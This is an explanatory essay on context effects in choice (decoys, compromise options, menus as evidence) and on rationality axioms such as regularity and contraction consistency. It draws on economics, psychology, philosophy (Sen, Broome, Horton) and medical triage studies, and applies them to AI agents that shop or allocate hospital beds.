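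The rule works only if the range on sale reflects what people want. *Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) derives that link from the behaviour of firms and shows that market equilibrium can produce both the compromise effect and *choice overload*, in which people buy less when they have more to choose from. The compromise effect requires some consumers who don't know which product suits them but do know how their tastes compare with other people's. If they can see a complete product line, they can use that knowledge to identify the right product. But fixed costs keep some products off the market, and a consumer who sees a shortened line has to rely on prior beliefs.

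In an example with invented numbers, the laptop shopper is a typical traveller who isn't sure how much battery life travelling takes. Light, typical and heavy travellers need either 6, 11 and 18 hours, which the shopper considers 60% likely, or 11, 18 and 24. If a third model isn't worth its fixed costs, the shop stocks the 11-hour and 18-hour laptops in both cases. The shopper then learns nothing from the range and buys B, the 11-hour laptop, because the first case is more likely. If the 24-hour laptop is also on sale, the second case must be true, so the shopper needs 18 hours and buys A. If the third laptop had a 6-hour battery instead, the first case would be true and the shopper would still buy B.

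Choice overload has a different explanation in the model, which the blog post *Why we like middle options, small menus* quotes at length. Firms introduce the most popular varieties first, so each further variety suits fewer people. A consumer who cannot tell the varieties apart and picks at random is therefore more likely to get a suitable one from a short list. Suppose four varieties suit 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of consumers. A random pick suits the consumer 35% of the time from the first two varieties and 25% of the time from all four. If a suitable product is worth $10, an unsuitable one is worth nothing, and each costs $3, buying is worthwhile from the list of two but not from the list of four. Adding varieties makes the consumer more likely to buy nothing, which breaks regularity if buying nothing counts as an option.

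The number of products may also be evidence about how much quality matters. In three controlled experiments and one natural experiment, the marketing researchers Bertini and Wathieu found that people will pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when the products appear in a crowded range. They suggest that people take a crowded range as a sign that other buyers care about small differences in quality, and so give quality more weight themselves.

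Firms know that consumers draw these inferences. In Kamenica's model, a firm may sell a *premium loss leader*, an expensive product of excessive quality that loses money but raises demand for the firm's other products. So what consumers can infer from a menu depends on the motives of whoever put it together.

### Evidence that people learn from menus

These models show that a rational shopper could produce the familiar context effects. In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997) tried to measure how much of the effect in people's actual choices comes from inference. They ran a standard context-effect experiment and also asked participants where they thought the available products lay on a line running from low price and quality to high. From those answers, they calculated how far the participants' beliefs alone should shift their choices. The predicted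 shift was two-thirds the size of the average effect, and it accounted for about half of the variation in the effect between product categories.

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie used a stricter design in 2014, with two applicants for a programming job. Candidate A had better grades but had written only 10 programs in the obscure language the job required, while candidate B had written 70. People who saw both candidates offered B the higher salary. When each person saw only one candidate, A got the higher offers. Few people know how many programs in such a language count as a lot, and seeing both candidates gives them a clue, so the reversal may not be the inconsistency psychologists usually take it to be.

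Sher and McKenzie therefore asked these participants how much experience they thought a low, an average and a high applicant would have. The answers differed widely depending on which candidates the participants had seen. The researchers then gave these answers, as background information, to new participants who each evaluated a single candidate. The new participants' salary offers showed the same reversal, although none of them had compared A with B. So the beliefs that people form from the menu are enough to produce the reversal. This doesn't prove that the first group's offers came from those beliefs, but it means that the reversal alone is not evidence of irrationality.

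Other findings are harder to interpret. *Effect of incomplete information on the compromise effect* reports three studies in which people chose the middle option more often when some attribute values were missing, as the inference account predicts. But the effect weakened when the researchers asked participants to infer the missing values, and also when participants could put off the decision. If the middle option's appeal came from careful inference, asking people to infer should not reduce it. Some participants may have used the middle as a safe choice when they couldn't decide. Context effects also occur in choices between gifts of coupons, where the options can hardly carry information about quality. This is consistent with the third of the effect that Zettelmeyer and colleagues could not attribute to inference.

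### Stating the information separately

If a third option matters only because of what it reveals, it should stop mattering once the chooser has that information from elsewhere. The diner's case gives precise predictions:

| What the diner knows | No frog legs available | Frog legs available |
|---|---|---|
| Only what is on the menu | Salmon (steak is worth 3.5) | Steak (9.1) |
| The restaurant is good | Steak (10) | Steak (10) |
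| The restaurant is bad | Salmon (2) | Salmon (2) |
| The kitchen serves frog legs but may have run out | Steak (9.1) | Steak (9.1) |

Only the first row describes a case where the diner's order should depend on what is available. The last row assumes that good and bad restaurants are equally likely to run out of frog legs. A diner who already knows that the restaurant is good learns nothing about its quality from the menu, so ordering steak only when frog legs are available would need some other justification.

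Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021), in *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, reversed the test by keeping the menu the same and removing the information it carried. Participants chose a newspaper subscription. One group could buy online access for $99 or print and online access together for $125. A second group could also buy print access alone for $125, which is worse than the bundle at the same price. A third group saw the same three options, but the researchers told them that the website was out of date and that the newspaper had not meant to offer the print-only subscription, although they could still buy it.

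Among participants who chose either online access or the bundle, 11 of 33 in the first group took the bundle, compared with 18 of 30 in the second and 8 of 31 in the third, even though the second and third groups had the same options. The second group also rated print access as more important than the other two groups did. Colantonio and colleagues conclude that people treat a set of options as deliberately chosen and infer from it which features matter.

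The experiment was small, and an earlier version with online access at $59 found only a marginal difference. The result might also arise because people pay less attention to an option after hearing that it is a mistake. A stronger test would be to tell some participants how much other subscribers value print access, without labelling any option a mistake, and see whether the print-only subscription still affected their choices.

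One way to hold the information constant is to show the agent every option first. A commenter in the online discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests limiting the axiom to choosers who have already considered all the options before they receive a smaller menu. The shopper could give the agent the specifications of all three laptops, then say which ones are in stock. The agent would then know about the 24-hour laptop even when it is out of stock, so it would have no informational reason to choose A when that laptop is available and B when it isn't. The stock list should be random, and the agent should know that it is, because otherwise it might infer that a missing laptop is faulty.

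This suggests a more careful version of the minimum requirement. If I stands for everything the agent knows, including what it knows about options it cannot choose, then regularity should hold with I fixed:

if x ∈ N ⊆ M, then p(x, M, given I) ≤ p(x, N, given I).

The diner and Sen's woman meet this condition, but an agent that switches to A because of a decoy it already knew about does not.

### What an informed agent can still learn

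A shopping agent often has product reviews, full specifications and the user's purchase history. How much the menu can add depends on how certain the agent already is. In the diner's case, steak is the better order when the probability that the restaurant is good is above 3/8. Seeing frog legs on the menu multiplies the odds that the restaurant is good by 8, and not seeing them multiplies the odds by 2/9. The menu can therefore affect the order only if, before the diner sees it, the probability is between about 7% and 73%. Whether or not frog legs are listed, a diner who starts at 90% after reading reviews orders steak, and one who starts at 5% orders salmon.

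After reading one review, the diner may still have something to learn from the menu. Suppose the diner starts at 50% and reads a bad review from a critic who is right nine times in ten about good and bad restaurants alike. The probability falls to 10%, which is still inside the range, so seeing frog legs on the menu would still lead the diner to order steak. With laptops, an agent that has an independent battery test of A and B would usually learn nothing more from a third listing. The agent is more like the diner when a product is too new to have reviews, or when the agent suspects that the reviews are fake.

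The same goes for learning about the market. A shopper who has seen only A and B would put the average battery life at 14.5 hours, and a 24-hour laptop would raise that to about 17.7. If an agent already has the specifications of 500 laptops, with an average of 13 hours, adding the 24-hour laptop raises the average by only about a minute, so the agent's view of what counts as a long battery life should hardly change. An employer's agent could likewise look up how much experience past applicants had, instead of judging 10 programs against 70. A new listing can still be informative if the market has changed since the agent's data were collected, for instance because a new type of battery has made 24-hour laptops cheaper.

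Wernerfelt's and Kamenica's shoppers need the range because they don't know their own needs. An agent that can see a user's calendar and past purchases may be able to work out that user's needs directly. If the user is never away from a socket for more than eight hours, B is good enough, and it doesn't matter how the user compares with other travellers or what else the shop sells. The range is still useful when a new user has said only that they travel "about as much as most people".

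Even a well-informed agent can learn from a menu that the user wrote. If the user sends links to A, B and the 24-hour laptop, the third link suggests that battery life matters more to this user than the agent thought, which is a reason to choose A over B. If the same three laptops come from a shop's search page, they reveal little about the user. An agent that buys A in the first case and B in the second may be serving the user well in both, though it could also ask how many hours the user needs.

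## When comparing options improves uncertain estimates

A third option can help an agent choose even if its presence on the menu reveals nothing about the shop, the market or the user. Suppose an agent is unsure what laptops A and B are worth, but can easily see that A is better than a third laptop, D. This comparison is evidence that A is good, and the agent has no such evidence about B.

### Three unknown values

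Suppose the values of A, B and D are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chooser can't observe them. When only A and B are on offer, each has an expected value of 0, so the chooser may as well toss a coin. Then D is added, and the chooser learns only that A is worth more than D. A's expected value rises to 1/√π, or about 0.56, because A is now known to be the larger of two draws. D's expected value is about −0.56, and B's is still 0. The chooser should therefore always take A. Adding D, which is never chosen, raises the probability of choosing A from 50% to 100%, which violates regularity.

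Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, give a version that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Three independent draws can fall in six equally likely orders. A is better than D in three of them (A, B, D; A, D, B; and B, A, D), and in two of those three A is also better than B. So once the chooser knows that A is better than D, the probability that A is better than B is 2/3.

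A chooser who already knew the exact values would learn nothing from the comparison, and the effect would vanish. Most choosers are in between, with a rating for each option and some doubt about it. Suppose A and D have the same rating, m, and the remaining uncertainty about each is normal with standard deviation t. Learning that A beats D then raises the estimate of A to

m + 0.56t.

The better the ratings, the smaller t is and the less the comparison adds. It also adds less if D's rating was already well below A's, because the result is then expected.

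Howes and colleagues connect the two-thirds result to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. That answer depends on the host knowing where the prize is and avoiding it. The two-thirds result likewise depends on how D became an option. If a seller made D by copying A and raising the price, A was certain to beat D, so comparing them gives no evidence about A, and the probability that A is better than B stays at one half.

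### Noisy arithmetic and the order of attributes

Howes and colleagues apply this reasoning to gambles, each offering a probability p of winning an amount v. Their simulated chooser makes two observations of every menu. One is a calculation of each gamble's expected value, p × v, with random error added. The other is a record of which gamble has the higher p and which has the higher v in each pair, with occasional mistakes. The errors in the two observations are at least partly independent, so each observation adds something to the other. The chooser also knows how probabilities and amounts vary in its environment. It picks the gamble i with the highest value of

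E[pᵢvᵢ | calculations, order of attributes, environment].

The researchers found these averages by simulating between one and fifty billion menus. For each combination of observations, they averaged the true expected values over the menus that produced it.

A simpler case, which can be worked out by hand, shows what a chooser can learn from the order of the scores alone. Each laptop has one score for battery life and one for cheapness, all drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From highest to lowest, two such scores average 2/3 and 1/3, and three average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The table shows what each laptop from the first section is worth on average to a chooser who knows only the order of the scores.

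| Third laptop | A, B, third if scores multiply | A, B, third if scores add |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22, 0.22, – | 1, 1, – |
| Decoy ($1,200, 16 hours) | 0.38, 0.19, 0.13 | 1.25, 1, 0.75 |
| Extreme option ($1,500, 24 hours) | 0.25, 0.19, 0.19 | 1, 1, 1 |

The decoy helps A under both rules. The extreme option helps A only if the scores are multiplied, because two middling scores have a higher product than one high score and one low one. So this argument doesn't justify a compromise effect in an agent that adds up points for price and battery life. Howes and colleagues also find that the size of the compromise effect depends on the distribution of payoffs in the environment.

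The researchers tested their model against choices that Douglas Wedell collected in 1991. In one pair of menus, people could take an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15, or a third gamble, the decoy. The decoy was a 78% chance of $10 in one menu, which is worse than the first gamble in both respects, and a 62% chance of $13 in the other, which is worse than the second in both respects. In about 20% of such pairs, people switched between menus, each time choosing the gamble that dominated the decoy. With three fitted parameters, the model matched Wedell's results to within 1.2 percentage points on average. It also correctly predicted that a control decoy inferior to both main gambles would have no effect. When the researchers fitted only the rate of switches in the opposite direction, the model still predicted the attraction effect but overestimated its size.

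The model also produces the similarity effect. Time pressure weakens the attraction and compromise effects, and in the model this happens because people make more mistakes about the order of attributes. The evidence is less favourable for *phantom decoys*, options that are visible but unavailable. If a phantom dominates A, the estimate of A falls in the model, and one study of gambles found that people chose such options less often. In experiments with consumer products, however, phantoms often made people choose the dominated option more. Another study found that people chose it more often when they knew in advance that the phantom was unavailable, and less often when they learned this only after choosing. Howes and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no simple way to distinguish these two situations.

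How much a chooser loses by ignoring the order of attributes depends on the error in the calculation. Howes and colleagues compared a chooser who used both the calculation and the order with choosers who used only one. When the calculation had no error, the chooser who used it alone earned the maximum, 75.69 on average, and knowing the order added nothing. As the error grew, that chooser's earnings fell faster than those of the chooser who used both.

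The amounts in this comparison were all close to 100, though, while the probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Taking the gamble with the highest probability would earn 75 on average, almost the maximum, and picking at random would earn 50. Knowing the order of the options on each attribute is less useful when the attributes matter about equally and options that are better on one tend to be worse on the other. In the simulations, reversals became much rarer once the correlation between p and v fell below about −0.9. At −1, every gamble was worth the same and the decoy drew choices away from the target. Competition pushes the attributes of real products toward a negative correlation, since a laptop with a short battery life won't sell unless it is cheap.

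### Which comparisons are easy

Dominance is not the only thing that makes two options easy to compare. Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, treats context effects as an imperfectly informed agent's best response to differences in ease of comparison. In this model, the *Bayesian probit*, the agent receives a noisy signal of each option's value, combines the signals with its prior beliefs, and chooses the option with the highest estimate. The errors in two signals can be correlated, and a high correlation means that the options are easy to compare. When there are two options with values uᵢ and uⱼ, the probability of choosing i is

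Φ(√(k/2) × (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(1 − r)),

where k is the precision of the signals, r is the correlation between their errors, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the values differ by 0.5 and k is 1, the agent picks the better option 64% of the time when the errors are independent and 94% of the time when r is 0.95. The errors are still there in the second case, but they mostly cancel when the agent compares the two signals.

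Natenzon's *Preference reversal or limited sampling?* (2016) applies the model to túngara frogs. The biologists Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan had played recorded male calls to females and noted which loudspeaker each female approached. In one condition, the females could hear call C but could not reach it. The table gives the percentage of females choosing each call, with the fits of Natenzon's model and of the best random utility model.

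| Calls available | Frogs (A, B, C) | Bayesian probit | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37, 63, – | 37, 63, – | 48, 52, – |
| A, B and C | 55, 28, 17 | 57, 26, 17 | 48, 35, 17 |
| A and B, with C audible | 61, 39, – | 60, 40, – | 48, 52, – |

The frogs' choices violate regularity, since A's share rises from 37% to 55% when C joins the menu. According to Natenzon, the data are about 360 times more likely under the Bayesian probit than under any random utility model. The good fit is less impressive because the probit has seven estimated parameters and the frogs' choices on all the menus supply only six independent percentages. The probit still scores better on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. It also predicted the last row correctly when Natenzon left that row out of the estimation, while the random utility model predicted 42% for A.

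Hearing C seems to matter more than being able to choose it. Frogs that heard all three calls chose each of A and B less often when they could also reach C. They therefore satisfy the version of regularity that holds information fixed, proposed in the previous section for cases like the diner's.

Learning from comparisons can also lead to the wrong choice, even though it does best on average over many random menus. The model estimates B's value at 1.96 and A's at 0.45, so B is the better mate, but most frogs that hear C go to A. A and C are easy to compare, and A usually wins, which raises the frogs' estimate of A.

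Natenzon infers the ease of comparison from the choices themselves. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, instead calculate it from the options' attributes. They divide the difference in value between two options by the sum of their differences on each attribute, with each attribute weighted by its importance:

|U(x) − U(y)| / Σ |βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|.

The ratio is 1 when one option dominates the other and close to 0 when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel. Suppose an hour of battery life is worth $40 to the laptop shopper. B saves $300 compared with A but gives up battery life worth $280, so it is $20 better and the ratio is 20/580, or 0.03. The ratio is 200/600, or 0.33, for B against the decoy and 1 for A against the decoy.

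In Shubatt and Yang's model, the chooser gets a noisy signal of which option in each pair is better, but not of how much better it is. With only two options, the chooser picks the better one more often than not. A third option can bias the choice. If A and B are hard enough to compare, and the third option is worse than both but easier to compare with A, the chooser picks A over B more than half the time, even if B is better. In the laptop example, this could cost the shopper $20. In the extreme case, where B can't be compared with anything, the loss could be any size.

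Their experiments support the measure of difficulty. When people faced the same two options more than once, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently on problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. Because these choices involved only two options, the results don't directly show that people learn from decoys in the way the model assumes.

### An option that changes the value of time

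Biologists have found another reason why breaking regularity can be optimal, even without uncertainty about what the options are worth. Howes and colleagues describe two models, published by Peter Trimmer in 2013, in which an animal chooses which herd of prey to attack, and prey it never attacks can affect which herd it should choose. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their argument requires that the options available now indicate which are likely soon, and that some options take longer to handle than others.

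University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates the result with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type A house earns $10,000 in two months and a type B house earns $19,000 in five. Each type is for sale half the time, independently of the other, and the developer waits six months when neither is. Choosing B when both are for sale earns an average of $2,667 a month, while choosing A earns $2,600.

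Suppose that type C, which earns $8,000 in two months, also comes up half the time. The developer buys C only when nothing else is available. But the developer now earns $3,308 a month by preferring A and $3,250 by preferring B. Long waits are rarer, so the developer's time is worth more, which favours the quicker job. If seeing a C today means more will follow, the developer should buy B from {A, B} and A from {A, B, C}.

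This argument could apply to an agent that accepts jobs for a building firm, because taking one job can delay a later one, but not to an agent that buys one laptop for one user.

### When one option is clearly better

In most experiments on the attraction effect, the target and the competitor are worth about the same, so people lose little by switching. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017) made the values unequal to see whether people would give up expected value because of a decoy. In their first experiment, 47 people viewed each menu for five seconds, with probabilities and amounts shown as grids of coloured squares. The target and competitor differed in expected value by 0, 3, 6 or 9 points. The decoy had a detectable effect at gaps of 0 and 3 but not at 6 or 9. So at a gap of 3, such as between a 20% chance of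 40 points (worth 8) and a 44% chance of 25 points (worth 11), some people took the worse gamble because of the decoy.

The second experiment removed the time limit and made the better option worth 0%, 20%, 100% or 300% more than the other. When participants read the gambles as sentences, the effect shrank steadily and disappeared at 300%. With grids, it also shrank but was still detectable at 300%. When participants judged the areas of rectangles, the effect was about 5% at gaps of 0% and 20% and had disappeared at 100%.

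Farmer and colleagues point out that this decline fits the rational account, since a large difference in value is visible despite the noise. A plain bias would explain the decline equally well. If a chooser added a fixed bonus to any option that dominates another, the bonus would decide close calls but make no difference when the gap was large. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to keep the gap constant and give the chooser better information about the values. A rational chooser's decoy effect would then shrink, while a fixed bonus would stay the same size.

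Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, looked for a link between reversals and earnings. Among 150 students who chose between gambles based on Wedell's, those who switched towards the target more often also chose gambles with a higher expected value. Hao and Lewis describe this analysis as exploratory and consider the result consistent with reversals coming from a good strategy.

It is weak evidence for that idea, because the two main gambles in each menu had about the same expected value. Students lost expected value mainly by picking the decoy, which they did more than 10% of the time. A pair of menus counted as a reversal only if the student picked the target in both, and so avoided the decoy twice. Careless students would therefore reverse less often and earn less, even if reversing had no benefit.

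Another 51 students chose between disaster rescue plans with the same numbers, such as a 40% chance of saving 25 people or a 30% chance of saving 33. They reversed about as often as the first group, but those who reversed more did no better. In later experiments, Hao and Lewis used attributes without an agreed order, and the attraction effect appeared in only some scenarios. They trace part of this variation to differences in how people rank the attributes. For someone who ranks them differently from the experimenters, the intended decoy may be the better option. A shopping agent can also misjudge which option is better if it treats a smaller screen as a defect when the user wants a small laptop.

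### When an AI agent can use this defence

The people in these experiments often had exact figures but couldn't reliably multiply a 29% chance by 42 points in their heads. An AI agent can do the calculation in code. If it does, it avoids this noise and has no reason to change its estimate of A when a decoy is added.

Uncertainty about the user's trade-offs doesn't justify a decoy effect either. Suppose the agent knows the price and battery life of every laptop but not what an hour of battery life is worth to the user. It should buy A if the figure is above about $43 and B if it is below. A is better than the decoy whatever the figure is, so the decoy gives the agent no evidence about whether the figure is above or below $43.

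The defence suits tasks where the agent must judge options from material that is hard to score, such as job applicants' writing samples or photographs of flats. It also requires the agent's comparisons to be more reliable than its ratings, or at least to have different errors. A developer can check this on samples of known quality. If it holds, an agent that scores each option separately misses useful information.

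The shift must also be the right size. Suppose an agent scores writing samples out of 100, and the uncertainty about each score has a standard deviation of 5 points. It gives A and D the same score, then reads them side by side and sees that A is certainly better. It should raise A by 0.56 × 5, or 2.8 points. A would then overtake B if B was 2 points ahead, but not if B was 5 ahead. If D had scored 7 points below A, the agent should raise A by only 1 point, and if D had scored 14 points below, by only 0.2. Most decoys are obviously inferior, so an agent that already scores them low should hardly react to them.

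The direction of the shift is easier to check. Adding a sample that is better than A should lower the agent's estimate of A, even if the added sample's author has withdrawn from the competition. A sample that is worse than both A and B, and equally easy to compare with each, should favour neither. More information about A and B should weaken these effects. If the agent knows that someone produced D by adding mistakes to A, its choice between A and B should stay the same.

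## Norms, fairness and triage

The menu can also change what an act means, or whether it is permissible. In an example by Amartya Sen, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest considers it rude to take the last apple because that leaves none for anyone else. The choice depends on the second apple even though it would give the guest no information about how the first one tastes.

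Write x for taking nothing, y for the first apple and z for the second. The guest's choices are

c({x, y}) = x and c({x, y, z}) = y.

Like the diner's two orders, they violate contraction consistency. Someone who politely avoids the largest slice of cake also violates it, because they take the small slice when the only other slice is medium, but take the medium slice when a large one is also available.

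### Consistent with what?

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) calls the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Two acts, unlike two statements, can conflict only in relation to some aim. The choices above conflict if the guest wants the tastiest thing on the table, but not if the guest wants fruit without depriving anyone. A guest with the second aim who took y from both menus would be rude despite satisfying contraction consistency.

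When someone delegates a choice, the request supplies much of what Sen says is missing. A shopper who asks for the best laptop for travel doesn't care which laptops are left unchosen, so an agent that switches between A and B because of a decoy acts inconsistently with that aim. The same agent might reserve parking at the shopper's office. If the shopper's hybrid car can manage without charging, the agent could properly take a charging space when two are free but leave the last one for a colleague with an electric car.

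Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. The guest might happily eat the last apple if the host handed it over. But an agent acting on the guest's instructions is not like the host, because a norm against taking the last apple would have little effect if guests could avoid it by having software take the apple for them.

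### When is the last apple a different option?

The standard reply to Sen is that the guest faces different options on the two menus. The longer menu offers "an apple, with another left for somebody else", while the shorter one offers "the last apple". A single ranking explains both choices if the guest ranks the first option highest, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. Contraction consistency no longer applies, because the option the guest took from the longer menu isn't on the shorter one.

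As in the diner's case, re-description without limits could excuse any choices. *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* discusses the worry that it would leave expected utility theory without normative content. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, credits the philosopher John Broome with pointing out that such re-description can make the requirements of rationality vacuous.

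In Broome's own example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because staying home would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle. The circle disappears if "home after turning down Rome" and "home after turning down mountaineering" are different outcomes, and Maurice ranks the first highest and the second lowest.

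In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome allows such a split only if the two outcomes differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can use this defence only if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one kind of staying at home over the other. The guest passes the test, because leaving an apple for someone else is a reason to prefer one outcome. A shopping agent that distinguishes "laptop A" from "laptop A bought from a page that also listed a decoy" fails it, because the shopper gets the same laptop at the same price.

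Broome's rule needs a prior judgement about which preferences are reasonable, so it saves the axioms by accepting much of what Sen said. It also conflicts with the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) calls this view moderate Humeanism and defends it against Broome, partly on the ground that standard decision theory already assumes a description of the problem that captures everything relevant. If an agent choosing for a user can write that description after it chooses, the axioms rule nothing out, so the user, or whoever is responsible for the people affected, should say beforehand which differences count.

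### Saving one child or two

In a case by the philosopher Joe Horton, adding an option makes an existing one wrong. Theron Pummer restates it in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Two children face a deadly threat. You can stand by, or you can give up your arms to rescue either one of them or both. Doing nothing is permissible, because the sacrifice is so large. Saving only one is wrong, because saving both requires no greater sacrifice. But if saving both were impossible, saving one would be permissible and even admirable.

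| Acts available | Permissible acts |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, save one | Do nothing, save one |
| Do nothing, save both | Do nothing, save both |
| Save one, save both | Save both |
| Do nothing, save one, save both | Do nothing, save both |

Contraction consistency, in the form that applies to shortlists, holds throughout the table, since every act permissible on the full menu is also permissible on each shorter menu that contains it. Sen's property β fails, because doing nothing and saving one are both permissible in the first row, but of those two only doing nothing is permissible in the last. The weak axiom for shortlists also fails, as it did for the laptop shortlist that dropped only the decoy once A arrived. Here, saving both beats saving one, while doing nothing is not ranked against either.

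Contraction consistency can fail when someone has to pick a single act. Suppose a person would lose their arms to save one child when only one can be saved, but would do nothing when they could save both. Each choice is permissible on its own menu, but together they violate contraction consistency. A moral rule that only specifies which acts are permissible on each menu does not guarantee consistent choices across menus.

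Horton objects that the two claims also seem to imply that a person who isn't going to save both children ought to save neither, even if they would willingly save one. Pummer answers that saving only one child is wrong, but conditionally permissible given that you are not going to save both. An agent that handles donations could need this distinction. Suppose a donor may keep their money or give it to either of two charities, one of which would save two lives with it and the other one life. If the donor refuses to fund the first charity for a bad reason, the agent should not conclude that it must withhold the money from the second.

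### An urgency rating and a bed

Triage involves deciding how urgent each patient's condition is and who gets the resources, and a new patient affects these two decisions differently. The Emergency Severity Index, which many American emergency departments use, has five levels. Level 1 is for patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention, and level 2 is for those at high risk. Levels 3 to 5 depend on how many resources, such as tests or scans, a stable patient will probably need. None of these definitions depends on the other people in the waiting room, so a patient's level should not change when somebody else arrives.

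A bed is different because giving it to one patient denies it to another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates predicting risk from allocating resources, using a simulation with 500 patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. It calculates the benefit of giving a patient a resource by multiplying the resulting reduction in risk by a weight for severity. The table applies that formula to three invented patients waiting for two monitored beds.

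| Patient | Urgency level | Risk without bed | Risk with bed | Severity weight | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 2 | 30% | 10% | 5 | 1.0 |
| Quentin | 3 | 20% | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Rosa | 2 | 24% | 10% | 5 | 0.7 |

If only Priya and Quentin are waiting, both get beds. If Rosa arrives before anyone has moved in, the best pair is Priya and Rosa, with a total benefit of 1.7, compared with 1.4 for Priya and Quentin and 1.1 for Quentin and Rosa. Quentin loses his place, but his condition hasn't changed, so his urgency level should stay at 3. The agent is still consistent, because it chooses between pairs of patients and a better pair became available.

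In this simple case, a new arrival can cause an existing patient to lose a bed but never to gain one. This is contraction consistency applied to several places at once. Anyone who gets a bed when the list is long still gets one if other people are removed from it. An agent would violate this if Rosa's arrival led it to give Quentin a bed he wouldn't otherwise have had.

Even this condition has exceptions. Suppose both beds are in the same room, Quentin and Rosa have influenza, and Priya doesn't. Sharing the room with either of them would expose Priya to a risk that lowers the total benefit by 1.2 on the same scale. With only Priya and Quentin waiting, the best plan is to admit Priya and leave the other bed empty, for a benefit of 1.0. When Rosa arrives, admitting Quentin and Rosa is worth 1.1, so Quentin gets a bed and Priya loses hers. A single ranking of room plans still explains both decisions,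 and the exception depends on a medical fact that someone can check. If Quentin and Rosa tested negative for influenza, the switch should disappear.

Fairness may also require a lottery. If two patients would benefit equally from one bed, tossing a coin gives each a one-in-two chance. With three such patients, a lottery would give each a one-in-three chance, which satisfies regularity. But once the coin has landed, the hospital should not toss it again, even though the patients and the bed are the same. *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* considers a similar case, due to the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to either child outright. The paper argues that her preferences conflict with at least one of two consequentialist assumptions: that considerations irrelevant to an agent's values should not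 determine her choices, and that choices should look only forward. A triage agent therefore needs a record of any lottery it has held.

### Physicians choosing among treatments

A few menu experiments have tested doctors, though they varied the treatments on offer and not the patients. For *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed one of two versions of medical scenarios to family physicians in Ontario, and 287 (77%) replied. In one scenario, a patient with osteoarthritis of the hip was about to see a surgeon, and the physician could also start a new drug. Collins reports in *More options, more action* that 72% of physicians prescribed the drug when there was only one to consider, but only 53% prescribed either drug when there were two.

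The share who referred the patient without a new drug therefore rose from 28% to 47% when the second drug was added, which breaks regularity. Some physicians probably couldn't decide between the drugs and fell back on the existing plan. No norm makes it improper to prescribe a drug just because a second one exists, and the patient's condition was the same in both versions. Redelmeier and Shafir found similar discrepancies among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about carotid artery surgery, and among legislators deciding about hospital closures. However, they described the psychological factors as "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions", in a passage that the Stanford University News Service quoted.

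Later studies cast doubt on the osteoarthritis result. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, repeated the scenario with 190 physicians and found no difference between one drug and two. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite of the original effect in a randomised trial with 402 American physicians. In an updated version of the hip scenario, 57.5% added a drug when offered one option and 67.8% did when offered two. In a second scenario, a patient with back pain asked for more of an opioid, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead. With one suggestion, 30.5% of physicians switched, compared with 56.4% with two or more.

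Unlike the 1995 result, these figures are compatible with regularity. The existing plan lost support as options were added, and with two suggestions each drug got about 28% on average, slightly less than a single drug got alone. But the figures fit neither simple model of similar options. If physicians had treated the extra drugs as clones, the drugs' combined share would have stayed near 30%. Luce's rule with equal weights would have given 47%, 57% and 64% for two, three and four drugs, but the actual figures were 55%, 59% and 55%. Altinger and colleagues suggest that a list of several alternatives may convey an implicit recommendation. If so, the physicians learned from the menu, as the diner did.

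Schwartz and Chapman (1999), in *Are More Options Always Better?*, gave 40 internal medicine residents three patient cases and found that adding a decoy, a drug inferior to one of the options, made residents more likely to choose that option (the attraction effect). With so few residents, the size of the effect is uncertain. If one drug is worse than another for a patient and the resident already knows both, adding the worse drug gives no ethical or medical reason to favour the better one over a third drug.

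### AI triage with different patient lists

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have systematically tested whether an AI system changes its verdict on two patients when only the other patients on the list change. Many researchers present only two patients at a time, which rules out such a test. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) asks which of two patient messages is more urgent, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares pairs of patient profiles. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) varies the stakes by asking models either which patient to schedule first or which should get the last treatment slot, but both versions involve only two patients.

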